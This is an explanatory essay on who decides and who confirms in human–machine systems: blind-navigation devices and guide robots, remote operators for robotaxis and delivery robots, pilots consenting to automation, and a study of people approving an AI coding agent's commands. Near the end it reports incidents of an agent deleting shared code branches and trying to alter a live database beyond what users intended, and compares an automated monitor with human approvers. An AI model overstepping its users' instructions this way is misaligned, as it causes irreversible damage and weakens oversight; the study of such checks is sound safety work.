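*Exploring Levels of Control for a Navigation Assistant for Blind Travelers* (Ranganeni, Sinclair and colleagues, 2023) describes how later inventors divided control between the user and the device. The user of the GuideCane (2001) pushed it and pressed buttons to choose a direction, while it steered around obstacles. CaBot (2019), a motorised suitcase, set the pace as it led its user to a destination. The Augmented Cane (2021) steered while the user controlled the speed, but the user could not enter a direction. None of these designs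 settles who should judge the traffic at a road, and a robot's autonomy in a corridor is a poor guide to the answer.

*Crosswalk Guidance System for the Blind* (Son, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) describes a pair of goggles programmed to detect pedestrian signals and give spoken directions across the street. The goggles successfully guided visually impaired people at an outdoor crosswalk. Signal detection was usually reliable, but it needed careful tuning to reduce false detections in a small number of cases. The goggles could advise the wearer but could not physically hold them back.

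Glide, from the Seattle company Glidance, can hold its user back to some extent. It has two wheels at the bottom of a long handle, and the user pushes it while it steers. Glidance's founder, Amos Miller, who is blind, first tried motorised wheels. He told The Robot Report that being pulled by a robot felt like being grabbed by the hand: "You're now just a trolley". Without motors driving the wheels, Glide cannot start across a road until the user pushes it.

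Glide can brake, however. *I Drove Glide* reports that it stopped when a man stepped in front of it, which felt to the tester like pushing it into a soft barrier. New Atlas' *Camera-packin' AI assistive device is like a white cane on steroids* lists spoken and vibrating alerts for turns, stops and obstacles, and says the camera can identify crosswalks, doors and stairs.

Recognising a crosswalk is much easier than judging whether it is safe to cross. The depth camera has a range of 15 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in just over a second. A camera may detect a car before it can measure the car's distance, but New Atlas mentions no warning of approaching traffic. Glide's brakes also give it only a limited way to refuse, because it weighs about 3.5 kilograms and users could pick it up at a kerb, as they are meant to do at stairs.

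The table compares the guide dog with current devices. For devices tried only indoors, the second column gives the user's closest equivalent to the decision to cross.

| Guide | Who decides to go | What the user learns from it | Can it refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dog | The handler, by voice | Movement and hesitation, felt through the harness | Yes, by not moving | In everyday use |
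| OKO app | The user | Whether the pedestrian signal is red or green | No | In use on a phone by 2023 |
| WeWalk Smart Cane 2 | The user | Obstacles ahead, and navigation directions | No | Sold since 2025 |
| Glide | The user, by pushing | Turns, stops, obstacles and crosswalks | It can brake, but its ability to stop for traffic is unproven | First factory units reported in June 2026 |
| Suitcase robot in a Tokyo museum | The user, with a button (indoors) | Obstacles and crowds, and the surroundings on request | It stops when its way is blocked | Research version of a robot used in public buildings |
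| Binghamton robot dog | The user, by choosing a route (indoors) | Routes, walking times and surroundings | A remote expert controls its movement | Research |

The last of these, from Binghamton University in New York State, suggests routes aloud and waits for the user to choose. In *Guide dog 2.0*, Muntinga (2026) reports that seven legally blind people tried it in an office building and preferred the version that both explained the route and described the surroundings. In a simulation using requests from students who were sighted or whose vision was not specified, it identified the right destination 94.8 per cent of the time when it could ask follow-up questions. That figure measures how well it understands where someone wants to go, which is easier than deciding when to cross a road.

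### What customers can buy

Of the devices individuals can order, Glide is the closest to a guide dog, but Miller confirmed in Double Tap's *Why Glidance Delayed the Glide Until 2026 & Your Questions Answered* that its delivery had been delayed to spring 2026. The announced price was $1,499 plus $30 a month. In June, Charli-Jo (2026), a British customer, reported in *It looks like Glide really is going to launch*, a post on a forum for blind technology users, that the first manufactured units were coming off the production line, though she did not expect to receive hers that year. In October, Glidance's *Glide Demo Days & Events* still advertised 15-minute trials in American cities and invited visitors to join a waiting list.

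Short demonstrations cannot show how well Glide works near traffic. In a forum discussion, *Midway through 2025 and glide only Alpha 2.0?* (2025), one commenter said he would have preferred the team to go out on the street for a demonstration.

The WeWalk cane does much less. Engadget's *The WeWalk Smart Cane 2* (2025) describes a white cane that warns of obstacles by vibration and sound and costs $850 before the optional voice subscription. An owner who commented on Charli-Jo's post wrote that his beeped all the time, whether or not there was an obstacle. This is only one person's experience, but a constant warning doesn't help the user decide when to stop.

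### How much control users wanted

Ranganeni and colleagues tested an early Glide with nine blind or low-vision people aged 19 to 80. Miller was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent test of his product. Participants walked slowly behind the device in an office building, and an experimenter stepped in before any collision.

In the first part, Glide steered each participant three times along a fixed route with four turns and a pillar to avoid. In the second, it braked at junctions, an experimenter described the choices, and the participant twisted the handle to pick a direction. At a T-junction, the brakes stayed on until the participant chose. If someone picked a direction with no path, Glide braked briefly and then released, in effect rejecting the choice.

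Participants made fewer errors with practice, where an error meant drifting out of line behind Glide and risking a collision. The average fell from 3.33 errors on the first guided walk to 1.25 on the third. When participants chose the direction themselves, averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. This does not show that having control made them safer, because everyone did the guided walks first and the routes differed.

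The participants' opinions are more useful here. About three-quarters were comfortable with the path when Glide chose it, and all were when they chose the direction themselves. But they found choosing more mentally demanding, and four said they would use the fully guided mode in unknown or crowded places. Two would use the fully guided mode all the time, and one would never use it. Only one person suggested using the mode where the user chooses the direction to cross streets. With nine participants, one changed answer moves a percentage by 11 points, so it is safer to conclude that preferences vary than to rank the modes.

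Preferences can also change with experience. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six blind people aged 18 to 69 used a suitcase-shaped robot in three sessions over three weeks at the Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. They moved between exhibits and met crowds, queues and obstacles in narrow places. They pressed a button to set off, and the robot then steered and avoided obstacles.

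When the robot could not continue, it described what was in the way. Participants could press one button to make it say "Excuse me, please move", another to make it ask bystanders for help, and a third to get a description of the surroundings. They could also deal with the situation themselves, as one did by moving two suitcases that blocked the path.

At first they pressed the buttons partly out of curiosity, but over the weeks they increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded places and acted for themselves in quieter ones. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people preferred to take over when a robot got stuck. Bystanders sometimes stepped aside at once and sometimes misunderstood the robot. Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026), quotes Hata as saying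 that choices vary "from moment to moment" as well as from person to person.

But mistakes are usually less serious in a museum than on a street. A visitor who ignores the robot and walks into a queue usually just has to apologise. The visitor can also take as long as they like to ask for a description, press another button and try again, whereas the traffic at a kerb may have changed by the time the description ends. The study shows when six people wanted a robot to speak for them, but not when they would trust it to judge a gap between cars.

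To keep the museum robot's explanations short, the researchers instructed the language model that wrote them not to use phrases such as "I do not know" or "I cannot judge". This avoids useless announcements in a museum, but it would be dangerous at a road crossing, where "I cannot judge" may be the most important thing a blind user could hear.

### Robots that disobey

Mirsky and Stone propose that robots should learn the guide dog's skill of refusing, and they divide it into five steps. Take a handler who says "hop up" when a car is coming:

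1. The robot has a standing goal of keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out the handler's present goal, such as reaching a shop.
3. It works out the handler's plan, including which of several crossings the handler means to use.
4. It checks the command against its standing goal and finds that stepping out now would be dangerous.
5. It decides how to respond, perhaps by waiting or by leading the handler to another crossing.

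This is a research agenda, not a working robot. Kim and colleagues built a narrower system, a four-legged robot that predicts where it and its user will be after each possible movement and filters out movements that would cause a collision. In simulation with perfect sensors, 32 per cent of walks were free of collisions without the filter and 96 per cent with the best version of it. With noisy sensors, the figures were 52 and 84 per cent, and one version of the filter led to slightly more collisions per walk than no filter. The filter looks only one movement ahead, which is enough to avoid a wall but not to judge whether a car will arrive in five seconds.

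The prediction covers the person because a path that suits the robot may not suit its user. Popular Science's *Can this robot help solve a guide dog shortage?* describes a 2022 experiment in which a guide dog nudged its owner around a pallet. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, also detected the pallet but led the person over it at an awkward and possibly dangerous angle.

Understanding the command is just as difficult. Kim and colleagues found that handlers make two main kinds of mistake: they face slightly the wrong way, or they give a command too early or too late. If a user says "turn left" before reaching the corridor, a robot that obeys literally turns into a wall. Kim and colleagues want it to take the next available left turn instead, or to stop if there is none. Refusing outright would leave the user stranded over a sensible command given at the wrong time.

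Holding an early command and acting on it later is risky at a kerb. Suppose the user says "forward" just as a car approaches. If the robot waits for the car to pass and then sets off, the robot has chosen the moment to cross. By then the user may have heard the car and changed their mind, or may be caught off balance when the handle moves. A robot that refuses a command to cross should therefore discard it and wait for a new one.

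The robot must also distinguish a dangerous command from one it has not understood. If it mistakes a dangerous command for an unclear one, it might ask, "Did you say forward?" The user will answer yes, which confirms the command but does not address the danger from the car. If it mistakes an unclear command for a dangerous one, it refuses unnecessarily, and a user who is often refused this way may learn to insist.

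When a guide dog stands still, its handler may not know whether it has seen a car or is just distracted. A robot could do better by giving its reason. Mirsky and Stone note that a robot, unlike a dog, could speak to its handler and ask questions. The handler would know to wait after hearing "Car from the left" and to repeat the command after hearing "I didn't hear you." This helps only if the robot identifies the reason correctly.

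### Who should decide

One argument for leaving the decision to the blind traveller is that blind people already make it. *I'm Just going out for a while, I may be some time* (Charli-Jo, 2026), by the British Glide customer, argues that every independent journey means calculating risk, and that canes, dogs and human guides can fail too. She wants to walk to the supermarket without waiting for someone to take her, and to judge for herself whether the device is worth the risk. Chieko Asakawa, who runs the Miraikan and worked on the museum study, told Lindahl that many users want to be able to choose.

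Mobility instructors Troisi and Sauerburger similarly teach their students to assess how risky a crossing is, but let each student decide how much risk to accept. A robot that refused every uncertain crossing would hold every user to its manufacturer's risk limit, and would prevent journeys that some people now make with a cane.

The argument against leaving the choice to the user is that a choice doesn't help much if the person lacks the facts. On the street that takes seven seconds to cross, a pedestrian who hears nothing cannot know about the car five seconds away. If a robot stops there and asks "Cross now?", the user may reasonably assume that its cameras have found the road clear, while the robot's designers may be counting on the user to check. If the user says yes, they both step out without either having confirmed that the road is clear.

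Letting the robot overrule its user has drawbacks too. Mirsky and Stone want it to have that power in specific dangerous situations, but acknowledge that this may conflict with respect for the user's autonomy, and that designers who allow it become accountable for the consequences. They note that the robot would need enough force to stop the handler without causing harm. A robot that pulls someone back from the kerb could make them fall.

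Guide dog handlers choose their routes and take their own risks, but still accept a dog's refusal to walk in front of a car. A robot could divide decisions the same way if it refused only when it had detected a specific danger, and otherwise told the user what it could and could not see. A robot with a short-range camera could accurately report "No car within 15 metres", but a user who had learned to compare warning times with crossing times would know that this left them little time to cross.

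## What happens when the person who confirms is in a remote control room?

Driverless taxis and delivery robots may have nobody on board to ask, so they still depend on people in remote control rooms. A remote operator has only what the vehicle's cameras and other sensors send, and often sees the street for the first time when the question arrives. A blind traveller at a kerb, by contrast, can hear the traffic, feel the harness or handle move, and step back.

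### Watching, answering and driving

Remote staff may supervise a vehicle, assist it or drive it. In supervision, a person watches the video and has to notice trouble without being prompted. In remote assistance, the person waits for a request from the vehicle, then replies with a fact, an approval or a suggested path, while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. Remote driving is a form of takeover, because the person steers and brakes from a distance.

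The remote operator's role matters most when the connection drops. If the operator was only watching, the vehicle keeps driving unwatched. If the vehicle was waiting for an answer, it can keep waiting as long as it has stopped somewhere safe. If the operator was driving, the vehicle must bring itself to a stop.

Much of the public detail about these jobs comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles, and his office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies described their own practices, and the inquiry did not test whether their systems work as described.

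Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, described the narrowest form of remote assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that a lorry can request context from a specialist when it encounters a situation such as an unusual road closure, and that it follows the specialist's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Of the seven companies whose letters Markey's office published, May Mobility and Motional come closest to confirmation, because their cars propose a plan that an agent can approve.

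| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's own | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
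| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene and suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely. They may take over only when the car is at a standstill and everything else has failed, and may drive at no more than 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at about 3 km/h, but it told Markey that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

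### A delivery robot at the kerb

At a crossing, a delivery company could use any of the three arrangements, and a slow connection affects each of them differently.

Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and a command takes another quarter of a second to travel back. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that half-second, so when an operator who is watching stops the robot, the car is that much closer than it would be if someone equally quick had pressed a stop button beside the robot. An operator who sends "go" is also judging an old picture, but the robot can check the road again before it leaves the kerb. When the operator is driving the robot, the delay affects every correction.

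Starship says its pavement delivery robots decide for themselves whether to cross a road. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), the robots cross only at places the company has mapped in advance, such as zebra crossings, traffic lights and unmarked crossing points. Their sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. On its help page, Starship says, "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." It does not explain there who helps the robot if the doubt persists.

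A car at 50 km/h covers 90 metres in about six and a half seconds. That is slightly less than the seven seconds a pedestrian needed to cross the street in the mobility instructors' example. On a similar street, a robot at walking pace could set off before an approaching car came into range and still be crossing when the car arrived. Starship says its robots sometimes start to cross and then reverse when they detect a car. Reversing helps near the kerb, but a robot in the middle of the road may have to travel as far to go back as to finish crossing.

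Coco, a Los Angeles company, has relied more on people. When its competitor Serve Robotics launched a more autonomous robot in about 2022, TechCrunch named Coco among the companies whose remote operators monitored deliveries and took over the driving when a robot stopped or needed help. Coco now claims that its Coco 2 robot operates fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers, and can use streets and bike lanes at up to 21 km/h (Jones, 2026, *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*). Human workers still help to track congestion. Jones does not describe how the robot determines whether it is safe to cross a street, and gives no test results.

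In 2022, Serve said that its robots turned off the video feed and drove without a person in some Los Angeles neighbourhoods, but could ask for help at any time. The robots turned the video back on while crossing intersections, so a person could still see the most dangerous part of the trip. TechCrunch does not say whether an operator had to approve the crossing or only watched it.

### Two broken bus shelters

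On 24 March 2026, a Coco robot crashed into the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. Coco blamed "environmental conditions and operator judgment", according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news report republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which researches robotics. The robot's sensors had difficulty detecting the glass in the dull light. A remote operator then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

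The operator apparently mistook a bus shelter's glass wall for a gap. A person on the pavement might have noticed a reflection or realized the shelter had a wall there, but the operator was looking through the robot's cameras in the same poor light. Coco said the sensors had not malfunctioned, but that they could not show either the robot or the operator what was there.

Two days earlier, a Serve robot had crashed through another Chicago bus shelter. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three internal sensors had failed at the same time and the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. He did not blame an operator. According to GRASP Lab, both companies use remote operators to monitor the robots and help control them, so Serve had not removed people entirely by 2026.

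Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco told its operators that robots must never travel through a shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training. Coco's rule is sensible because it doesn't depend on the operator seeing the glass, but the operator still has to recognise the shelter and remember the rule. Coco said this was the first incident of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

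### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus was facing west on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was heading east with nobody inside, on the other side of an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction.

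The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to the NTSB. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with its stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

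Texas law required all of those drivers to stop and remain stopped. The car was therefore right to stop when the cars around it kept going, and it sent the agent the relevant question. The agent's answer removed the reason for waiting. If the car had stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms, it would have broken no law.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send a query to the remote agent. The NTSB gives only the sequence of events, not the reason for the query. It also has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer, or whether the car would have moved off without an answer.

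Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection, but neither explanation looks strong. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't change much in a picture of a stationary bus whose lights were flashing throughout.

The NTSB published this account in March 2026 as a preliminary report. When it opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The investigation was still open in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. In the commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus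 Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman writes that the final report could take up to 24 months and that its recommendations will not be binding.

### School bus cases in which the software decided

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before January, but those earlier cases had a different known cause. Waymo described it in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

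The filing does not mention a remote agent. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. It finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, so all 3,067 vehicles it recalled in December already had the new software. A week after the installation, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. All 19 happened before the agent's wrong answer in January.

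In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not verify this.

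NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many followed a wrong answer from a person and how many resulted from the software alone. The two causes need different remedies, because changing how a car predicts a bus's movements will not stop an agent from wrongly answering "No".

### What weakens a remote answer

A remote agent's view usually comes from the vehicle that needs help. Zoox says its staff can see and hear what the car detects and see its planned actions. Motional's agents have access only to the exterior cameras and sensors. An agent may recognise something the car could not identify, but not something that a lorry, glare or rain hides from the camera.

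Suppose a robot wrongly judges 1 crossing in 1,000 to be clear, and its operator overlooks 1 danger in 10. If the operator spots the dangers the robot misses as often as any others, requiring both to approve cuts unsafe crossings to 1 in 10,000. But if the robot misses a car because glare hides it in the video, the operator, who sees the same video, will probably miss it too. If all the robot's errors are of this kind, the rate stays close to 1 in 1,000 even though the company pays an operator to check.

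The Austin question combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, which made the answer harder to interpret. "No" could have meant that it was another kind of bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Only the first two would have been reasons to drive on. The prompt also left out that the car might go if the answer was "No". An agent who knew this might have looked longer.

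Delay matters more for remote driving than for answering a vehicle's questions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's median delay from abroad is 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 3.5 metres. The agent's thinking time adds much more delay. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in five seconds the same car moves about 70 metres. An answer based on what the agent saw can therefore be wrong by the time the vehicle receives it.

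Companies also have reason to want quick answers, since a car waiting for one may be blocking traffic. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional tracks successful completions and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. An agent can shorten the time on every request by looking less carefully, but an error counts against them only if somebody finds it. Waymo checks samples of its agents' work for errors. When it finds a mistake, it withdraws the agent's certification until they have retrained. It did not disclose how many errors it finds.

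Fatigue may add to the problem. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The companies ban or restrict personal devices, train their staff and encourage tired agents to stop. These precautions are reasonable, but none of the letters includes the agents' catch rate, so we can't tell how well the precautions work. The wider evidence on careless approval gives some reason to doubt that they are enough.

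### How many cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars for each agent. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who answers it and then waits for the next one, usually from a different car. Waymo says its agents don't try to watch 43 video feeds at once, which would be impossible for one person.

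Waymo's other figures give a rough ceiling on how much help each ride can receive. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, the company has 11,760 hours of agents' time a week for more than 400,000 rides, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. The true average must be lower, because some agents deal with collisions, police officers and towing, and all of them must sometimes wait for work.

Workloads could vary widely under that ceiling. If an answer takes 15 seconds, agents could handle up to seven requests per ride or spend most of the shift waiting. The ratio of cars to people is therefore little use for judging time pressure unless the company also publishes how often the cars send requests. Averages also don't show surges, such as when a storm or a road closure makes many cars send requests at once. Zoox says it reduces the number of cars available to riders, or brings in more staff,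 when its agents become too busy.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people help their cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he concluded safety practices varied widely across the industry. He then wrote to the head of NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, and frequent requests for help would not by themselves prove that its cars are unsafe, since a car programmed to be cautious might request help often. But without the number of requests, nobody outside the companies can check the claim that human help is rare.

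### Advice or control

Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its agents advise the car, which makes the decisions. In its letter to Markey, the company says that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent replies. It therefore calls the raw number of requests immaterial, and adds that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Motional also reports a decline, but only in the share of one kind of request. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, which does not show that the total has fallen.

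The companies also argue that remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions. A serious incident in January 2026 fits this account. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child who had run into the road. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote agent called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. The car should handle such braking itself, as it did here, because no agent could have responded in time.

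Every company told Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. In a Waymo video, an agent suggests a path and the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to ride in front of it. The car can make that check because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But in Austin, the agent answered a factual question from the car, which may have had no firm assessment of its own to check the answer against.

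The word "advice" covers both situations, but the first protects the car's independence much better. Markey's office was therefore right to say that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance, though one case cannot show how often their cars accept a wrong answer.

Waymo also points to a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which visited one of its centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. Waymo claims that, across 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The audit and the crash figure are useful for judging training and overall safety, but neither measures how often agents give wrong answers.

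### Should safety depend on the link?

Kashani of Serve argued against relying on remote operators when he launched the company's more autonomous robots in about 2022. He told TechCrunch that using remote driving as a safety measure requires "100% reliable LTE networks and 100% mistake-free operators", and that no company can consistently have either. A robot may need a person just when the video is delayed or the connection has dropped. He wanted robots to stay safe without anyone in the loop, and said Serve's had features including automatic crash prevention and emergency braking.

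The car companies also design for a lost connection. Aurora says a lorry will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if its request goes unanswered. Motional's cars stop or stay stopped if the link fails, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office objects that a car which has to stop when it loses contact depends on people more than its maker admits. Such a car does depend on people to finish its trip, but if it can reach a safe place alone, it does not need the link to avoid a crash.

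A remote agent's wrong answer is harder to design for than a missing one. The vehicle can detect a lost connection and wait, but a wrong answer arrives on time and looks exactly like a correct one. In Austin, the car might have stayed safely stopped in front of the bus if the connection had failed.

Serve's own crash shows the limit of Kashani's argument, since removing the operator does not help when all the relevant sensors fail together. Kashani accepted that robots would need people in unfamiliar situations, but he wanted a robot to be safe before anyone answers. A robot that needs double approval, for example, is safe while it waits at a kerb.

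## Do people check before they approve?

Ordinary use rarely shows how often people catch unsafe proposals, because usually nobody goes back to work out which ones should have been refused. Experimenters therefore plant proposals they know to be bad and count the refusals. In two such experiments, one with airliner pilots and the other with paid software testers, participants let many bad proposals through.

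### Eight flawed descents

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The researchers were interested in a future system in which clearances would arrive as digital messages and the aircraft's computers would carry them out with the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot had to notice to refuse or correct the automation's proposal.

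There were two main kinds of conflict, which Olson and Sarter had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for a delivery robot.

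| Conflict | In the aircraft | At a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible goal | A clearance to descend to a height above the present one | An order to cross to the pavement the robot is already on |
| Inappropriate goal | A clearance that breaks another flight constraint or a regulation | An order to cross against a red signal |
| Implementation: too little | The automation does less than the pilot expects | The robot crosses one lane and stops |
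| Implementation: too much | The automation does more than the pilot expects | The robot crosses, then continues over the next road |
| Implementation: wrong manner | The automation does the task in an undesirable way | The robot crosses diagonally |

Pilots often failed to detect conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

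These were trained professionals doing a familiar kind of work. They also met a conflict on every descent, presumably far more often than on normal flights, so they had more reason than usual to be suspicious. Neither a lack of skill nor a long run of uneventful flights explains what they missed.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, summarises a review of decisions made under time pressure. It found that people use less information or use it less thoroughly, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and settle on one strategy. A hurried pilot might therefore read the height in the clearance, see the same height on the display and accept, without checking what else the computer is about to change.

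### Looking for what one expects

Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments in turn. According to Olson, they check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This is efficient, but it makes it hard to detect when the system also does something unexpected.

When air traffic control moves a landing to a parallel runway, the pilot enters the new runway into the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. On the Boeing 757, the computer also deletes the height limits stored for the approach. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. But for a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to obey them. The pilot checks that the display shows the new runway and continues, and the aircraft may then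 violate one of the deleted limits.

Checking for expected changes works better when the computer does too little, because the pilot looks for a change and doesn't find it. When the computer does too much, the pilot finds every expected change, so the check succeeds and the extra action goes unnoticed.

People can open the right display and still miss an error. In Olson's simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed one error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A product that recorded only whether users opened the details would have counted all these pilots as having checked.

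Pilots also lost track of what the automation did for them. When the system loaded clearances automatically, they were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. Some did not know their current altitude, so when the aircraft began to climb, they tried to work out what was wrong with the autopilot. A pilot may approve an altitude that is already loaded without reading it, which isn't possible when entering it by hand.

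More experience did not always help pilots detect the errors. Those with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect them. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, presumably because they had less reason to question a clearance. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection, so distrust evidently isn't enough if the pilot doesn't know what to look for.

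A second person isn't a reliable remedy either. Olson cites research on cockpit automation by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors. Both crew members see the same displays and have a similar understanding of the automation, so they tend to miss the same things.

### One dangerous command per tester

Software agents ask for approval much more often than aircraft do. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company in which an agent did more than its user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of a project's code branches. Another tried to change the structure of a live database.

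Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

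Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated checker, a language model that reviews each action before it runs. The checker blocked 937 (89 per cent) and did equally well however long the session had lasted.

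The comparison also shows how much the testers would have added to the checker. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

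The testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated to the checker's, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and they should have refused about 16 of the missed commands, or 13.6 per cent. Presumably some of the commands looked harmless to both.

The checker and the testers tended to miss the same commands, but this overlap had only a modest effect because the testers caught so few. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the checker alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 90.5 per cent.

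### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic published these results to justify an upcoming change that would make automated checking the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. The company does not list the commands it used in the experiment, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused or the checker would have blocked in the same sessions, so readers cannot compare how often each wrongly stops safe commands.

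The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A tester might notice a command that deletes everything and approve it anyway because nothing in the test environment is worth saving. A developer might check more carefully when their own project is at stake. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so it is unclear which way the setting biased the result.

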